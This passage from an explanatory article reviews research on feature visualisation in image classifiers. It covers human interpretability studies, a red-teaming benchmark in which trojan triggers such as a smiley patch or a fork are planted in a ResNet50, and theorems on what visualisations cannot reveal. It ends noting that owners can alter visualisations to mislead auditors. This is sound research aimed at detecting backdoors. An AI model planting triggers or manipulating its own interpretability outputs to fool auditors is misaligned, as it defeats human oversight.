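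Low scores with generated images on the newer networks don't necessarily mean that their units are harder to understand. The visualisation method was developed mostly on GoogLeNet. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but could not revisit every other choice. The method also tends to leave static in images from newer networks, and this static is hard to match to anything.

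The earlier trials all used photographs from the very ends of a unit's range. A further experiment, more worrying for anyone who reads class images, tested the ordinary ResNet50 with slightly less extreme ones. It took the exciting photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses, so the photograph still excited the unit more than about 99 in 100 others did. Yet accuracy with generated images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs as references also dropped sharply, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

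One possible explanation is that a unit responds to one thing at the very top of its range and to something else just below. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of responses, which would suggest such a switch, but found a single peak with a smooth tail. This makes a switch less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a mixture of two causes can also produce a smooth curve. The tennis feature of Zhou and colleagues seemed to switch in this way.

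### Right answers without understanding

People can also choose the right photograph without understanding the unit. If the low-response references all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other is probably the answer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this shortcut helps by keeping the low-response references but replacing the high-response ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit.

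People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, both models from the 2023 study. In that study, the ResNet50 had seemed slightly easier to interpret, with a score of 83% against 80% for the transformer. The order reverses when these scores are compared with the new baselines, because the ResNet50 is 23 points above its baseline and the transformer is about 26 points above its own.

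The shortcut therefore inflates the scores in most of these experiments, but it can't explain why people score higher with photographs than with generated images. When Borowski and colleagues showed only one image that excites the unit, participants had no low-response references, and they still scored 9 points higher with photographs.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by ruling out a wrong answer. In one, participants click where a feature will appear in a new photograph, and in the other, they describe the feature in their own words. A click scores 100 at the highest point of a heatmap that estimates where the feature responds, and 50 where the heatmap has its average value. The researchers analysed about 13,400 responses on features from six vision transformers.

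The median click scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and 71 for DINOv2, a model of the same size trained without labels. Yet people were slightly more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features (3.68 against 3.61 on a five-point scale), even though those descriptions agreed less with one another. People's confidence is evidently a poor guide to how well they understand a visualisation.

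Features that respond within a small area were easier to locate and describe. Across the six models, the correlation between how concentrated the responses were and the click scores was 0.91, though six is a small sample. If the same holds within a model, people will tend to recognise a feature such as a dog's ear more easily than one spread over a whole lawn. Background features would then be harder to recognise than object features, which is a problem for anyone checking whether a model relies on the background.

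These experiments provide little evidence about generated images alone, because each explanation combined a MACO image with nine photographs and their heatmaps. Görgün and colleagues did test generated images alone in their study of VITAL. They point out that asking people how well an image fits a given word is the most biased of their three tasks, because people know from the word what to look for. Asking for a free description is closer to real use. But a correct description of the image may still describe the unit poorly, since VITAL can copy a background that the unit ignores.

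### Planting a feature and looking for it

In all these experiments, nobody knew for certain what the units responded to. The researchers could check whether a participant picked the right photograph, but not whether the pattern behind the choice was a real feature. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the features and planting them in the network.

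They trained a ResNet50 further so that 12 chosen triggers would each produce an unrelated label. Such a planted association is called a trojan. The triggers were of three kinds:

- **Patches.** A small picture pasted anywhere into a photograph changes the label. A smiley emoji, for example, produces "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** Redrawing the whole photograph in a certain texture changes the label. A jaguar pattern produces "vizsla", a breed of dog.
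- **Objects.** An ordinary object that happens to be in the photograph changes the label. A fork produces "cicada".

Half of the patches and styles worked in any photograph, and the other half only in photographs of one class. When Casper and colleagues tested the triggers on new photographs, each patch changed the label 92% to 98% of the time, each style 82% to 100%, and each object 31% to 43%.

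These measurements make this the most direct test of a visualisation method. They show that each trigger is a real feature before anyone looks at a visualisation, so there is a correct answer to compare it with. A participant can't succeed just by guessing which part of a photograph is usually important, because forks have no obvious connection to cicadas.

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods that generate images or search for patches. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best images for a trigger and chose from eight possible triggers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together. The table gives the average share of correct answers for some of the methods.

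| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class image, Fourier basis | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Class image, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Hidden units linked to the class, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

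A CPPN is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, and the optimisation adjusts the CPPN's weights instead of the pixels. The images in the first two rows were optimised to maximise the same logits of the same classifier, but people learned nothing from the Fourier images and a good deal from the CPPN ones. The choice of which variables to optimise can therefore determine whether a real feature becomes visible. The difference of about 26 points is a little over two standard errors if we treat the 12 triggers as a sample, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though tuning may account for part of it.

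The last three methods with their own rows in the table all use photographs during the search. Adversarial patches are patterns optimised to produce the target label when pasted into a variety of photographs. Robust feature-level adversaries do the same but use an image generator to draw the patch, which keeps it recognisable. SNAFUE looks for patches cut from real photographs that affect the network in a similar way. The evidence for ranking the methods is weak, since the feature-level adversaries beat the CPPN class images by only about one standard error. Searching inside photographs could still plausibly help, because it resembles the insertion test for a real feature.

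No method worked well for styles. A style covers the whole picture and has no outline, so a viewer may easily mistake it for the odd texture usual in generated images. Some images also misled people. Only one of 100 people recognised the strawberry trigger from the CPPN images, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. All 100 saw the same ten images, so their errors were not independent and are evidence of only one misleading set.

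A failure here means that the images did not reveal the planted feature, not that everything in them was an artefact. The "goose" logit still responds to geese as well as to the strawberry, so a class image of only a goose would show a real feature but miss the one that matters for safety. The benchmark is therefore better for measuring which features a method misses than which artefacts it produces.

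Finding planted trojans is probably also easier than real debugging. Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly. Participants also chose from a list that included the answer, which someone studying an unfamiliar classifier does not have. The usual alternatives to visualisation may be no better, though. Most of 16 heatmap methods struggled to locate the trojan patches better than a simple edge detector did, even when given photographs that contained them.

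A competition on the same benchmark ended in March 2024. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, a fine-tuned generator of feature-level adversaries set the new record. Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation was one of the other three featured entries, so its good path similarity did not make it the best method for finding planted features. The report on the results, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), concludes that helping people diagnose trojans reliably is still hard.

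### What the extremes of a function leave open

Better images might raise all these scores. Geirhos and colleagues asked what would remain unknown even if the optimisation were perfect. They treat the unit as a function *f* that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to a response between 0 and 1. The reader of the visualisation receives an image x_min where the response is lowest, an image x_max where it is highest, and the two responses f_min and f_max. This assumption is generous, because real optimisation runs usually find only a local maximum. The reader may then use any rule to predict *f(x)* for a new image *x*.

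The reader might predict the unit's response exactly or to within a small error, or might only be able to say whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

A function of a single number between 0 and 1 is enough to show the difficulty. Take

f(x) = x,

and compare it with

g(x) = 0 for x ≤ 0.9, and g(x) = 10(x − 0.9) for x > 0.9.

Both have the value 0 at x = 0 and reach their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so they can have the same visualisation. (*g* is also 0 at other points, but a slight slope would remove this tie without affecting the argument.) At x = 0.8, the first function gives 0.8 and the second gives 0. A reader has the same information in both cases, so must make the same prediction. Predicting 0.4 gives an error of 0.4 either way, and any other prediction does worse for one of the two. The reader can't achieve even the weakest grade of success for both functions, because 0.8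 is closer to the maximum and 0 is the minimum.

A third function *h* rises from 0 to 1 before x = 0.1 and stays at 1. It too can have the same visualisation, but its value at x = 0.8 is 1. The safest prediction is then 0.5, halfway between the extremes, with a possible error of 0.5. Someone who knew only the two extreme values could have made this prediction without seeing either image.

The main theorem generalises the example. For every function in a given class and every rule for predicting a function from its visualisation, the class contains another function with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong at some input by at least half the distance between f_min and f_max. Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than that, so the visualisation alone can't guarantee a better prediction. For such a guarantee, the reader has to know more about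 the function, and the table shows how much more.

| What the reader knows about the function | Exact value? | Approximate value? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | No | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It never falls, or never rises, as its inputs increase | No | No | No |
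| It is convex (never above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Not in general | Not in general | Only if the limit is small |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, the proven lower bound on the error is a quarter of the range instead of half. The functions *f* and *g* above are both convex, so assuming convexity doesn't make even the third grade of prediction possible.

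A limit on the slope has to be very strict to help the reader predict the function. If the slope never exceeds 1, then f(x) = x is the only function that can climb from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. With a limit of 2, one function can stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climb, while another climbs first and then stays at 1. Their values at x = 0.5 are 0 and 1, so the limit no longer guarantees an accurate prediction there.

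The result for linear functions with several inputs is surprising because a linear first-layer unit was the method's best case. Consider images with two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. This ambiguity arises from limiting each pixel separately, which pushes the maximising image into a corner of the allowed range and hides how much each pixel matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could remove the ambiguity. If one instead limits the length of the image as a vector, the maximising image is proportional to the filter and shows every weight's relative size. A constraint can therefore make a visualisation more informative, but deep networks are not linear, and the other rows of the table still apply to them.

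### Whether the theorems ask too much

By this standard, no finite set of tests would be enough, because for any 50,000 photographs there are two functions that agree on all of them and disagree on the next. Geirhos and colleagues say that their results extend to the photographs that excite a unit most, so the theorems are no reason to prefer those photographs to generated images.

A random sample of photographs, though, can support a claim about averages. Suppose someone writes down a rule for predicting whether a unit's response will be closer to its maximum or its minimum, then tests the rule on 1,000 randomly chosen photographs and finds it right for 900. With at least 95% confidence, the rule's accuracy on further photographs from the same source is within about 4 points of 90%. This holds for any function, however irregular, as long as the photographs were chosen at random and the rule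 was chosen beforehand.

Extreme images offer no such assurance, because the search selects them for being unusual. In the example, the extremes aren't enough even for a prediction that is good on average. The functions f(x) = x and *g* have the same extremes, but over the whole interval f averages 0.5 and *g* averages 0.05. The objection is a good answer to the claim that visualisation is uniquely limited, but it doesn't show that a generated image is as reliable as a random test set.

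A stronger objection is that the theorems describe the worst case, while people visualise ordinary trained networks. Proving that a misleading function exists doesn't show that training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions made of a few linear pieces, which a network could easily learn. However, their theorem about trained networks allows any training data, including data invented to produce the counterexample. It doesn't apply to networks trained on a particular dataset such as ImageNet, and they leave the question of typical networks open.

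People in the experiments would be very unlikely to reach 82% accuracy on GoogLeNet if its units were as misleading as the worst case allows. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction between this accuracy and the worst case, since a person's way of reading images may happen to suit a particular unit. The same person would be wrong about another function with the same visualisation, and nobody can yet tell in advance whether their reading will suit a given unit. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that visualisation is best for exploring and for suggesting hypotheses.

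The drop in accuracy in the 2023 study also resembles the simple example. Someone who has seen only the ends of *f* and *g* will be right about both near 0 and near 1, but wrong about at least one at 0.8. In the study, people shown generated images did fairly well on the most extreme photographs and close to chance on slightly less extreme ones. Success on the most extreme photographs is therefore poor evidence about the photographs a classifier is usually given. The result doesn't prove that the ResNet50's units behave like *g*, because people may also have failed to recognise what the images showed.

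A model's owner can alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. Experience with ordinary networks is therefore little help to an outside auditor if someone has a reason to mislead them.
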